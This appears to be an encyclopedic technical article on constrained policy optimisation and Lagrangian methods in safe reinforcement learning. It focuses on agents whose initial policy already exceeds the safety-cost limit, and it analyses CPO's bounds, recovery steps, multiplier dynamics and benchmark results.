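# Constrained policy optimisation and Lagrangian methods when training starts in violation of the safety constraint

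## The constrained learning problem and why training may start in violation

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It receives a numerical reward after each action and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which counts harmful or unwanted events, and limits how much cost the agent may incur. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and Lagrangian methods are two standard ways of training under such a limit. The theory of CPO is simplest when the agent's initial behaviour is within the limit. Often it exceeds the limit, and the two approaches then differ in what they do and what they guarantee.

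### The constrained Markov decision process

The usual formal model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), taken from a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, a reward for each such move, and a distribution over starting states. The agent chooses actions using a policy π, which assigns a probability to each action in every state. In modern work the policy is usually a neural network with parameters θ. The reward return J(π) is the average total reward under π, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ slightly below 1.

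A CMDP adds a cost function and a limit d. The cost return J_C(π) is the total cost that π incurs on average, discounted in the same way. The learning problem, as Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, state it, is then:

maximise J(π) over all policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

Their definition allows several costs, each with its own limit, but their experiments use only one. A policy is feasible if J_C(π) ≤ d. The excess cost is c = J_C(π) − d, so a policy violates the limit when c > 0. A violating start is a training run whose first policy has c > 0.

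Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym, a suite of simulated tasks, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In one task, a robot called Point can turn and move forwards or backwards, and earns reward for reaching a series of goal positions. The floor has circular hazards, and each time step the robot spends inside a hazard incurs a cost of 1. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and the cost limit is 25, so a feasible policy spends at most 25 steps per episode in hazards on average. A policy that averages 60 has an excess cost of 35.

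The limit applies to an average, so a feasible policy may still have an episode with 70 costly steps if costs in other episodes are low enough to keep the average within the limit. Limits from different papers are also hard to compare, because Ray and colleagues add up costs without discounting, while Achiam and colleagues define the return with discounting.

### Gradients, advantages and trust regions

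Algorithms in this family improve a policy in small steps. At step k, the agent gathers experience with its current policy. The algorithm uses this experience to estimate the policy gradient g, the direction in parameter space along which the reward return rises fastest, and a second gradient, b, for the cost return.

Both estimates use the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Here V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if it first takes action a and then follows its policy. A positive reward advantage means the action is better than the policy's average behaviour in that state. The cost advantage A_C is defined the same way, with costs in place of rewards, so a positive value means the action is more costly than average.

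Advantages also make it possible to predict the cost of a policy that the agent has never run. For a current policy π and a candidate π′,

J_C(π′) = J_C(π) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ),

where A_C belongs to π, the actions come from π′, and the states are those that π′ would visit. The identity is exact but unusable as it stands, because the algorithm has data only on the states that π visits. Substituting those states gives the surrogate, an estimate that is good when the two policies are similar and poor when they are not.

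The similarity of two policies can be measured with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Averaging it over the states that the current policy visits gives a distance between policies, and the trust region is the set of candidate policies whose distance from the current one is at most δ. Achiam and colleagues set δ to 0.01 in all their experiments. For small steps, the average divergence is close to ½ ΔθᵀHΔθ, where Δθ is the change in the parameters and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the divergence.

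### The two approaches

At each update, CPO searches the trust region for the policy with the highest surrogate reward among those whose surrogate cost is at or below the limit d. For an idealised version that replaces the trust region with a penalty on divergence, Achiam and colleagues show that every new policy meets the limit and that the update problem always has a solution, "as long as π0 is feasible". The practical version has a bound on how far a new policy can exceed the limit. When no policy in the trust region appears to meet the limit, the algorithm takes a recovery step that lowers cost and ignores reward.

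Lagrangian methods move the limit into the objective. The agent maximises J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), where the multiplier λ rises while the policy violates the limit and falls otherwise. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, describes λ as "a learned price of constraint violation". The policy may violate the limit until λ settles, and Achiam and colleagues point out that only the policy at convergence has a guarantee. The theory typically assumes strict feasibility, meaning that some policy meets the limit with room to spare, but it does not require the first policy to be feasible. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) states the strict feasibility assumption explicitly for its variant of the method.

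### How a violating start arises

Random initialisation is the most familiar cause. A new neural network chooses actions more or less arbitrarily, and according to *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) it needs numerous updates before it can satisfy a safety constraint. An experiment in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a picture of this. After 10 training iterations the policy could keep the system safe from only a small set of states, and from states with high velocity it broke the constraint. After 10,000 iterations that set was close to the one that an optimal planner achieves. The early failures came mainly from a lack of training. (The constraint in that experiment applied to individual states and not to an average cost.)

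Random initialisation does not always produce a violation, though. In the Circle task of Achiam and colleagues, a simulated four-legged robot called the ant earns reward for running around a large circle and incurs cost when it leaves a narrower safe strip. An untrained ant cannot run, so it hardly leaves the strip. In their Lagrangian baseline, cost stayed roughly within the limit until the ant learned to run at about iteration 350, and then spiked.

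Training can also start in violation for a second reason, which is that the policy was pretrained. An operator may train an agent for reward alone and impose a cost limit afterwards, or tighten a limit that the agent already meets. For example, a robot that averages 24 costly steps meets a limit of 25 but exceeds a limit of 10 by 14. A policy trained for reward alone is likely to violate the limit wherever the limit conflicts with the task. Ray and colleagues ran unconstrained algorithms on Safety Gym and found that they scored high returns by taking unsafe actions. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies* (Yang, Rosca and colleagues, 2020) studies learners that begin with a policy from demonstrations or from a teacher agent. Such a policy may hold useful cues for the task, but it is not guaranteed to satisfy the learner's constraints.

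A change of environment can also put an unchanged policy in violation of an unchanged limit, because J_C depends on the environment as well as the policy. Ray and colleagues recommend a transfer test of this kind, in which an agent is trained on a level 1 Safety Gym task and then moved to the level 2 version, where hazards are much denser. They frame the safety question as whether the agent can adapt quickly to the new requirements.

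The cause of the initial violation affects how much reward the policy can lose during recovery. A randomly initialised policy has little to lose, but a recovery step that ignores reward can erase skills that a pretrained policy took millions of training steps to learn.

A violating start also differs from a violation that appears later through estimation error. Because the surrogate is only an estimate, CPO can step from a feasible policy to an infeasible one, and Achiam and colleagues introduced the recovery step for this case. The new policy is then still within one trust region of a policy that met the limit, and sometimes the next ordinary update restores feasibility. With a violating start, there may be no feasible policy that close. The excess cost can be many times what one update can remove, so the algorithm may need many recovery steps in a row, and the guarantee for a feasible start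 does not cover them. In practice, a violating start is easy to distinguish because c is positive in the first batch of data, before any update.

### Constraints that an idle policy meets and constraints that need skill

Much of the disagreement over how to recover comes from differences in what the cost measures. Some constraints are passive, meaning that a policy can meet them by doing nothing. Examples include speed limits and hazard avoidance, as long as the robot does not start inside a hazard. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) includes a safe-velocity task with a speed limit that a robot standing still can never break. Others are competence constraints, which only a capable policy meets. A legged robot has to balance to stay upright, and an agent has to be good at its task to keep a minimum success rate.

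Under a passive constraint, an agent that only lowers cost learns to stop moving, which satisfies the limit but earns no reward. Achiam and colleagues saw something close to this when they replaced the limit with a fixed penalty in the ant's Circle task. A penalty coefficient of 1 gave policies with massive costs, while a coefficient of 5 gave policies that minimised cost and never learned to collect any reward. The Safety Gym results for Doggo, a four-legged robot, look similar. On its six constrained tasks, PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to the PPO algorithm, removed about 98% of the violation of unconstrained PPO, but its average return was 0.0 on a scale where unconstrained PPO scores 1. A random initial policy, unlike an idle one, moves about and may run into hazards, but it can always reduce its cost by moving less.

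An agent that takes only recovery steps still has to learn something under a competence constraint. *SafeExplorer* (2026) includes experiments in which a fall costs 1 and ends the episode, with a budget of 0.05, or at most one fall in twenty episodes. An agent that only lowered this cost would learn to stand but not to walk, although standing is a large part of walking. A minimum success rate requires it to learn more. In *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019), the agent minimises a cost subject to a lower bound on its expected return, reversing the usual roles of reward and cost. An untrained agent violates that bound almost by definition. Recovery steps are then ordinary reward learning, so an agent that takes only those steps learns the task but ignores the cost of performing it.

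Competence constraints are also harder to satisfy. In the *SafeExplorer* experiments with the fall cost, neither CPO nor PPO-Lagrangian found a feasible policy in the settings where the paper's own intervention method was needed. These results call for some caution because both algorithms were baselines in a paper proposing a rival method. Stronger evidence comes from runs that replaced the fall cost with a cost of 1 for every step outside a designated safe region, with a limit of 5. On the ant task, both algorithms met this limit, but the ant still fell at least 12 times as often with CPO, and at least 9 times as often with PPO-Lagrangian, as with the paper's method. A designer can therefore redefine the cost so that the limit is easier to meet without making the robot any safer.

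Whether a constraint takes skill to satisfy depends on the robot and its surroundings as much as on the wording of the rule. Safety Gym contains "gremlins", moving objects that the robot must not touch. They will hit a robot that stands in their path, so avoiding them takes some skill, even though the instruction sounds like the one about hazards. Staying upright is much easier for Doggo, because Ray and colleagues designed it so that uniformly random actions should not make it fall over.

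Results from one kind of task therefore don't necessarily apply to the other. On hazard tasks, a method that ignores reward during recovery can get under the limit by ceasing to move, and it may not resume the task afterwards. On balance tasks, recovery takes as long as learning to balance, and the reward may have been helping, since a robot rewarded for moving forward can earn more by staying on its feet.

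### Three different aims

"Satisfying the constraint" can mean that the final policy is feasible, that there are few violations over the whole of training, or that every policy the agent runs stays within the limit. The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) separates safe deployment, which concerns behaviour after training, from safe exploration, which concerns behaviour during it. Safe exploration covers both requiring few violations and requiring none.

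Training in a simulator usually needs to produce only a feasible final policy, because nobody is hurt when a simulated robot drives into a hazard. When a physical robot learns on the factory floor, the total harm during training matters too. Ray and colleagues therefore report the final policy's return and cost together with a cost rate, which is the average cost per step over all of training. If the limit is 25 per 1,000 steps, a cost rate of 0.025 means that training episodes met the limit on average.

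That figure can hide the fact that training started in violation. Suppose the Point robot trains for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes, and averages 60 costly steps per episode in the first 1,000 episodes and 20 in the rest. Its cost rate is 0.024, so the run passes even though its first 1,000 episodes averaged more than twice the limit. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a long run can "average away" early harm. Belouadah and colleagues propose three measures better suited to such runs: time-to-safety (how quickly the policy gets back under the limit), reward preservation (the share of reward it keeps while doing so), and violation frequency (how often it breaks the limit during training).

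Guaranteeing no violation at any time requires a stronger assumption. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proves that an agent can avoid all violation with high probability if it knows a strictly safe policy from the start. If such a policy exists but the agent does not know it, the paper's second algorithm keeps total violation below a fixed bound, however long training lasts. Later work also relies on safe starting policies. The safety proof in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the initial policy is safe, then that each successor is. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes a set of prior policies whose expected cost lies below the limit by a margin. In both cases "safe" still refers to expected cost, so individual episodes may exceed d.

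The term "zero constraint violation" can be misleading. *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that a policy which solves its constrained problem never leaves the safe states once it starts in one. This guarantee applies to the finished policy, state by state, and the agent may still have caused violations during training. Ray and colleagues doubt that standard model-free methods, which learn from experience without building a model of the environment, can come close to avoiding violations throughout training if they also discard old data, because they have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

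The strictest aim is to satisfy the constraint throughout training. If the agent's initial policy is over the limit, it fails this aim in the first episode unless a policy already known to be safe gathers the data in its place.

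## Constrained policy optimisation and the case for keeping every update feasible

Achiam and colleagues designed CPO for agents that can do damage while they are still learning. Their example is an industrial robot arm learning to assemble a new product. During training, the arm might break itself, damage the plant or injure people nearby. Each intermediate policy controls the arm for a time, so Achiam and colleagues argue that every policy should satisfy the constraint, not only the last one.

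Training in a simulator does not always remove the problem. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, point out that developers of navigation robots have limited data, so they run intermediate policies on the physical robot to collect more. Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, uses the same reasoning to argue against fixed penalties on cost. Even a penalty that leads to a safe final policy does not require the earlier policies to be safe.

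The argument is strongest when the agent starts out safe and could stay safe. If the first policy already exceeds the limit, the same concern about harm during training is a reason to get under the limit quickly. CPO's theory offers much weaker assurances about doing that than about staying under the limit.

### A bound on the cost of the next policy

CPO uses the surrogate to estimate the cost of a candidate policy π′. In symbols, the surrogate cost is

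L_C(π′) = J_C(π) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ),

with actions from π′ but states from the current policy π. The central theorem of Achiam and colleagues limits the error that comes from using the wrong states.

In the proof, let ε be the largest absolute value that the average cost advantage of π′'s actions takes in any state. Averaging over the states the old policy visits, instead of those π′ visits, then changes the average advantage by at most ε times the total difference between the two distributions of visited states.

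That difference depends on how much the two policies' actions differ. The proof measures this in each state with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the action probabilities. The two distributions of visited states differ by at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average of this distance over the states that π visits. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because one changed action can alter every later state.

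The trust region limits KL divergence and not total variation, so the proof needs a conversion. Pinsker's inequality provides it: the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. If the average KL divergence is at most δ, the average total variation distance is at most √(δ/2). Putting the pieces together gives

J_C(π′) ≤ L_C(π′) + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)².

A matching lower bound holds for reward, with reward advantages in place of cost advantages. These bounds use the average divergence across states, which the algorithm can estimate from samples, whereas earlier bounds used the largest divergence in any state.

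### The surrogate problem and its guarantee

The bound leads to an idealised update with strong guarantees. At each step, the algorithm maximises the reward surrogate minus a penalty on divergence, subject to

L_C(π′) + β√D ≤ d,

where D is the average KL divergence between π′ and π, and β is large enough to cover the worst-case error. Any policy that meets this condition really is feasible. If the current policy is feasible, the problem also has at least one solution, which is to change nothing: D is then zero and L_C(π) = J_C(π) ≤ d. It follows, one update at a time, that a run with a feasible first policy stays feasible throughout and that its reward never falls.

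Achiam and colleagues did not use this update in practice because the penalties are steep when γ is close to 1, so the policy would move in very small steps. CPO replaces the penalties with a trust region, so the conditions become L_C(π′) ≤ d and D ≤ δ. The surrogate cost must now meet the limit with no allowance for error, so the true cost may exceed it. Proposition 2 of the paper bounds the excess:

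J_C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)².

Here π_new is the policy after the update, d is the cost limit, δ is the size of the trust region, γ is the discount factor, and ε is the worst-state cost advantage defined above, with π_new as the candidate.

The experiments in the paper used γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01. With these values, √0.02 × 0.995 / 0.005² is about 5,629, so the bound is d + 5,629ε. If ε is 0.1, meaning that in the worst state the new policy's actions change the expected future cost by a tenth of one unsafe step, the bound allows the cost to exceed d by 563. But if each unsafe step costs 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 1/(1 − γ) = 200, so the bound excludes no policy. It falls below 200 only when ε is below about 0.035. With γ = 0.9, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the permitted excess would be about 1.3, and the maximum possible cost would be 10.

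A smaller trust region would tighten the bound, but reducing the permitted excess to 1 at γ = 0.995, with ε held at 0.1, would require a δ of about 3 × 10⁻⁸, roughly 300,000 times smaller than the value in the experiments. In practice, δ would not have to shrink as much, because ε also shrinks as the two policies become more alike. However, the trust region limits an average over visited states, while ε is a maximum over all states, so a sharp change of behaviour in one rarely visited state can keep ε large.

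Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, derive bounds of the same form for a constraint that instead limits the probability of a high cost. They note that such bounds loosen as γ approaches 1 unless δ also shrinks, and that the bounds, like those for CPO, do not account for error in estimating advantages and costs from samples. Proposition 2 is therefore more useful as evidence that the update rule is sensible than as a figure for a safety case.

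### Computing the update

For a small trust region, the surrogates are close to linear in the parameters and the divergence is close to quadratic. CPO therefore solves an approximate problem for the change in parameters, Δθ:

maximise gᵀΔθ, subject to c + bᵀΔθ ≤ 0 and ½ ΔθᵀHΔθ ≤ δ,

with the gradients g and b, the excess cost c and the matrix H as before. The network may have thousands of parameters, but this problem has only two constraints. Its dual, an equivalent problem whose unknowns are prices on the constraints, has only two unknowns: a price λ on cost and a price η on divergence. (The CPO paper writes ν for the first and λ for the second.) Once the algorithm has both prices, the step is

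Δθ = (1/η) H⁻¹(g − λb).

The coefficient λ plays the same role as the multiplier in a Lagrangian method, but CPO computes it from scratch at every update, whereas a Lagrangian method adjusts the previous value.

Two further quantities make the solution easier to read. The first, s = bᵀH⁻¹b, measures how much a small change of policy can alter the cost. The second, r = gᵀH⁻¹b, is positive when changes that raise reward also tend to raise cost. If the best step for reward alone would meet the limit, λ is zero and CPO takes that step. Otherwise λ = (r + ηc)/s, and substituting this into the formula splits the step into two parts:

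Δθ = −(c/s) H⁻¹b + (1/η) H⁻¹(g − (r/s)b).

The first part changes the predicted cost by exactly −c, which brings it to the limit. This uses c²/(2s) of the divergence that the trust region allows. The second part uses the rest to raise the predicted reward without changing the predicted cost.

Inverting H takes too much computation for a large network, so the algorithm approximates H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b iteratively with the conjugate gradient method. The resulting step may still break the surrogate constraints because it comes from an approximation to them. A backtracking line search therefore tries the full step and then shorter and shorter ones until the sample estimates satisfy the constraints. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls CPO "more mathematically structured" than PPO-Lagrangian but harder to implement.

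### When the current policy is over the limit

For a policy above the limit, changing nothing is no longer an acceptable solution, so the update problem may have no solution at all. Whether it has one depends on how far the predicted cost can fall within the trust region. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

|bᵀΔθ| ≤ √(bᵀH⁻¹b) × √(ΔθᵀHΔθ) ≤ √s × √(2δ).

The largest possible reduction is therefore √(2δs), and a step in the direction −H⁻¹b achieves it. The approximate problem has a solution exactly when

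c ≤ √(2δ bᵀH⁻¹b).

The paper's appendix gives the test for an unsolvable problem as c > 0 and c²/s > δ. The threshold is δ instead of 2δ because the appendix writes the trust region without the factor ½. An implementation that copies this test but keeps the ½ in its trust region will switch to recovery too early.

With δ = 0.01 and s = 800, one update can remove at most 4 units of predicted cost. A policy with an excess of 3 passes the test, and its update uses 56% of the allowed divergence to remove the excess and the other 44% to improve reward. The Point robot from the earlier example fails the test because its excess is 35.

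When the test passes, the bound on cost still applies. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives the step of the proof that applies the general bound to a policy satisfying the surrogate constraint. The proof requires L_C(π_new) ≤ d but not J_C(π) ≤ d, so Proposition 2 also holds when the starting policy violates the constraint, provided CPO solves the surrogate problem exactly. The guarantee is as loose as before and does not cover the linear approximation.

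The guarantee on reward no longer holds when the current policy exceeds the limit. Proposition 1 of the paper states that a trust-region update lowers the reward return by at most √(2δ)γε/(1 − γ)², where ε now refers to reward advantages. The proof relies on the current policy being one of the update's options. Its surrogate gain is zero, so the best option must have a gain of at least zero. Achiam and colleagues write that CPO inherits this guarantee because it is a trust-region method. But the surrogate constraint excludes the current policy when it exceeds the limit, and every remaining option may have a negative gain.

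The two-part step shows how this can happen. Removing the excess changes the predicted reward by −cr/s. If reward and cost rise together, r is positive and this change is a loss, which the second part of the step may be too small to make up. The reward return still falls by no more than the predicted loss plus the worst-case error. This bound is weaker than Proposition 1's because the predicted loss depends on the task, so the limit is no longer fixed.

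### The recovery step

If the problem has no solution, CPO takes the recovery step

Δθ = −√(2δ / bᵀH⁻¹b) H⁻¹b,

followed by a line search. This is the step that lowers the predicted cost most within the trust region. The reward gradient g does not appear in it.

Achiam and colleagues call the rule principled because it continues the ordinary update. As the excess c rises towards √(2δs), removing it takes up more of the trust region, until no room is left for improving reward. The constraint's multiplier λ grows without limit, and the ordinary step becomes the recovery step. For any larger excess, CPO keeps using the recovery step, as though λ were infinite.

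This reasoning is convincing for a policy just past the boundary, where any solution would have to be almost identical to the recovery step. It is less convincing for a policy far above the limit, which needs many updates to become feasible in any case. Updates that also preserved some reward might take only slightly longer, and the limiting argument doesn't justify ignoring reward throughout the recovery.

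The paper gives no bound on how many recovery steps a run may need. In the example above, if each step removed exactly 4 units and s stayed the same, the Point robot would need eight recovery steps to bring its excess from 35 down to 3, and then one ordinary update. With batches of 50,000 steps (50 episodes), it would run nine batches above the limit and take 8,550 more steps in hazards than the limit allows over those batches. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that every prediction is correct and that the cost stays equally responsive.

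Proposition 2 does not cover these steps, because the surrogate cost of the new policy is still above d. The general bound guarantees only that each new policy's cost exceeds the current policy's by at most √(2δ)γε/(1 − γ)². With the experimental settings, this term is far too large to guarantee any progress.

A recovery step does not protect reward either. To first order, it changes the reward return by −r√(2δ/s). On tasks where reward and cost rise together, each step therefore lowers reward. Where reward rises as cost falls, as when a robot needs balance both to earn reward and to avoid falls, recovery can raise reward. A policy trained for a long time on reward alone is near a peak, where g is close to zero, so its first recovery steps should lose little reward. The loss per step then grows as the policy moves away from the peak.

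Recovery may also stall before the cost falls to the limit. Suppose a robot's route passes between two groups of hazards and clips both. Moving the route slightly to either side brings it into more hazards, although a long detour would avoid them all. The policy is at a local minimum of cost, where b is zero. The formula fixes the step's length in terms of divergence, so the proposed step stays just as long when b is nearly zero, but its direction is mostly sampling noise. A line search that requires lower cost would reject the step, and the policy would stay where it is. An ordinary update might have moved the policy away from this minimum to increase reward, but CPO takes no ordinary updates while the excess cost is larger than one step can remove.

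In CPO's published pseudocode, the line search enforces the surrogate constraints, including L_C ≤ d. Implemented as written, this check would reject almost every recovery step when training starts far above the limit, because CPO takes these steps when no nearby policy appears to meet the limit. A working implementation needs a weaker check, for example that the surrogate cost falls.

Later methods revise the step. *ACPO* (2023) adds the reward gradient to it, and *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) looks for updates that lower cost while preserving reward. Tangri and Calliess still use a pure cost-lowering step as the last of three tiers, for cases where no policy in the trust region has a predicted average cost within the limit.

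### Running CPO from a violating start

Contrary to a common claim, CPO can run from a violating start. The published algorithm accepts any initial policy and takes recovery steps where necessary. The guarantee for the idealised update does require the first policy to be feasible, and this condition is easy to mistake for a requirement of the algorithm. A violating start removes the assurance that every policy will be feasible, along with the bound on lost reward.

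Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, provide direct evidence of recovery from an unsafe start. They extended CPO to tasks in which several agents each control part of a simulated robot, such as some of an ant's legs, and must keep it out of unsafe areas. Their algorithm, MACPO, uses the same recovery step as CPO, and a comment in the pseudocode allows an unsafe first policy. They ran each task with five random seeds. Starting from unsafe policies, MACPO steadily reduced its safety cost, quickly satisfied the constraints and then kept to them. Their Lagrangian variant also recovered, and although it was less exact early in training, it generally earned more reward.

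The paper's explanation for easy recovery does not fully fit runs that start in violation. Gu and colleagues reason that each update is small, so a feasible policy must be close by. That is true after a single bad update from a feasible policy, but when the first policy is unsafe, small updates make recovery take longer. Their safety theorem, that every policy in the sequence satisfies the constraints, also cannot hold for such a run. The experiments support CPO's recovery step better than the theory does, although they used a multi-agent variant on tasks that its developers designed.

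Some accounts make the opposite mistake and omit the conditions. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, for example, describes CPO as having a lower bound on performance and an upper bound on violation in every iteration. When training starts in violation of the constraint, the upper bound does not cover recovery steps, and the proof of the lower bound fails until the policy is feasible.

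The method of Chow and colleagues depends more heavily on a feasible start. Each update needs a feasible baseline policy, normally from the previous iteration, to build a constraint for every state. They show that CPO without its line search is a special case of one version of their method. For violations caused by approximation error, they add a safeguard update that lowers cost, as CPO's does. But every algorithm they tested in their simulated navigation task, including their own, settled above the limit of 100. They attribute this to approximation error and randomness in the task, and suggest that the limit may have been too strict.

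### The 2017 experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on the Circle task and on a second task, Gather. In Gather, the robot earns 10 points for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb. They tested a simple point-shaped robot and an ant on both tasks, and a humanoid only on Circle. The cost limit in Circle was 5 for the point robot and 10 for the ant and humanoid. In Gather it was 0.1 for the point robot, or roughly one bomb in ten episodes, and 0.2 for the ant. Results are averages over five random seeds for the point robot and ten for the others.

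*Constrained Policy Optimization* compares CPO with two baselines. The first, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), maximises reward and ignores cost. It exceeded the limits, which confirmed that the constraints conflicted with the tasks. The second is a primal-dual method that uses the same trust-region updates as CPO but carries its multiplier over from one iteration to the next. The paper reports this method's results for the better of two multiplier learning rates.

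CPO brought the cost close to the limit in all five settings, and for the point robot it followed the limit almost exactly. The primal-dual method usually met the limit by the end but often overshot or overcorrected before then. Its clearest failure was a spike in the ant's Circle task, where cost rose faster than the multiplier could. CPO avoided this because a sudden rise in cost changes the weight it puts on cost at the next update. CPO's reward was no lower than the primal-dual method's.

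In most of these runs, Achiam and colleagues constrained a stricter quantity than the actual cost C. They used C⁺ = C + Δ, where Δ is a safety margin that is never negative, and called this cost shaping. For Δ they used the predicted probability that the agent would enter an unsafe state within the next 5 steps for the point robot in Circle, or the next 20 for the ant and the humanoid. A small neural network made this prediction and learned from new data at each iteration. They left the margin out for the point robot in Gather, where episodes lasted only 15 steps.

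Cost shaping almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors in the ant tasks, though CPO came close to the true limit even without it. Shaping also makes cost rise before the agent reaches an unsafe state, which should help a recovery step find a useful direction when unsafe events are rare. But the shaped cost C⁺ is never lower than C, so if the limit stays the same, a policy that narrowly meets the real constraint can start in violation of the shaped one. CPO may then take recovery steps that the real constraint does not require.

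The appendix reports another problem, which matters more when training starts in violation. With the ant and the humanoid, one setting of the advantage estimator greatly overestimated the cost gradient, and CPO took unsafe steps. The solvability test depends on the same gradient, b. If b is too large, s is too, and the test can pass even when one update cannot remove the excess cost. CPO then takes an ordinary step that removes less cost than predicted and uses part of the trust region to improve reward when it should be recovering.

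The paper reports no separate results for runs that began above the limit, so its experiments show that CPO can hold cost near a limit, but not how well it recovers from a large initial excess. Achiam is more cautious about the comparison in his thesis than in the 2017 paper, writing that the results "suggest an edge for CPO" but that the story is complicated, and that the later Safety Gym benchmark exposed the method's limitations.

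The choice of initial multiplier in the comparison assumed a safe start. The primal-dual runs normally began with a multiplier of zero, which Achiam and colleagues say "makes sense when the initial policies are feasible". If the initial policy violates the constraint, the first update with a zero multiplier optimises only for reward, even though the first batch of data already shows that the cost is too high.

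They also tried an initial multiplier of 1,000 with the point robot. This kept the cost within the limit but could substantially reduce the return. Chow and colleagues saw a similar sensitivity in their Lagrangian baseline, where a large initial multiplier made the updates too conservative and a small one led to more constraint violation. They chose the value by grid search.

Achiam and colleagues argue that a high initial multiplier is not an adequate solution in general, because it falls while the agent is safe and may be too low when the agent learns a new and more dangerous skill, as the ant did. The wording in the thesis is weaker: "may not be adequate". This objection concerns violations that appear later in training, so it does not count against using a high multiplier to remove an excess present from the start. The paper reports no run with an initial value between 0 and 1,000.

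## Lagrangian methods and the case for tolerating early violations

CPO switches to a special update when the policy is too far above the limit. A Lagrangian method runs the same update whether or not the policy is feasible, and only the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight on cost, changes. Researchers who favour the method consider this a strength when training starts in violation, because the algorithm does not need a feasible initial policy and the agent can keep learning its task while its cost comes down.

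The method is also easy to adopt. The *Lagrangian Methods* documentation page for OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, describes the change to standard algorithms as minor and lists six that the library supports in this way. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) states that its Lagrangian method can handle kinds of constraint that CPO does not cover, such as a limit on the average torque in a robot's motors.

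Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that Lagrangian methods approach a good trade-off between return and cost over time but are not inherently safe. The case for tolerating early violations therefore rests on the quality of the final policy.

### The Lagrangian and its multiplier

The Lagrangian combines the two returns into one objective:

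L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

For a fixed λ, finding the policy that maximises L is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The term λd does not depend on the policy, so the agent receives its reward minus λ times its cost at every step. With λ = 2, an extra step in a hazard is as bad as losing 2 units of reward.

The algorithm maximises L over policies and minimises it over λ. The derivative of L with respect to λ is −(J_C − d), so a small downhill step gives

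λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)).

Here η is the learning rate for the multiplier λ and is unrelated to the η that weights divergence in CPO. The maximum keeps λ from becoming negative, because a negative λ would reward the agent for incurring cost.

In principle, each update to the multiplier λ should use the best policy for its current value. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) analyse this method, called dual descent, in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, but note that training a policy to convergence before every update to λ may take too much computation. Most implementations are primal-dual methods, which alternate small updates to the policy and to λ.

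OmniSafe's version of PPO also divides the policy objective by 1 + λ, so the reward has a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and the cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 0 only reward counts, and at λ = 9 cost has nine tenths of the weight. When λ is very large, the update does almost nothing but lower cost, much like CPO's recovery step, though a Lagrangian method usually reaches that point gradually.

### From a violating start to the limit

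Suppose training starts with a positive excess cost c and a multiplier of zero. If the policy update comes first, it optimises for reward alone, so the excess grows on a task where reward and cost rise together. The multiplier rises only after this update, by ηc, and may at first be too small to bring the cost down.

A trust-region version of the Lagrangian method moves the policy in the direction H⁻¹(g − λb). To first order, this changes the cost in proportion to r − λs and the reward in proportion to q − λr. Here r = gᵀH⁻¹b and s = bᵀH⁻¹b, as in CPO's update, and q = gᵀH⁻¹g measures how much a small change of policy can raise the reward. The cost therefore starts to fall once λ exceeds r/s.

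If r is positive, an update lowers the cost when λ is above r/s and raises the reward when λ is below q/r. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality guarantees that r/s is never larger than q/r, and an update with λ between the two values does both. A recovery step cannot do both when r is positive.

This range narrows as the two gradients align more closely. With q = 4, s = 1 and r = 1, it runs from 1 to 4. With r = 1.9, where almost everything that raises reward also raises cost, it shrinks to between 1.9 and 2.1. If r is zero or negative, the reward keeps rising however large the multiplier is, and when r is negative, even a multiplier of zero lowers the cost.

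A policy that has already trained for reward alone gains less from continuing to learn the task during recovery than one that has not yet learned it. Its reward gradient g is close to zero, so any positive λ points the update mostly towards lower cost. If the algorithm also scales each step to fill the trust region, the result is nearly a full recovery step.

The multiplier keeps rising as long as the policy's cost is above the limit d, even after the cost has begun to fall, so the multiplier peaks when the cost reaches the limit. It can then fall only while the cost is below d, so the policy usually overshoots and gives up more reward than the limit requires. If the multiplier falls too far, the cost rises above d again and the cycle repeats.

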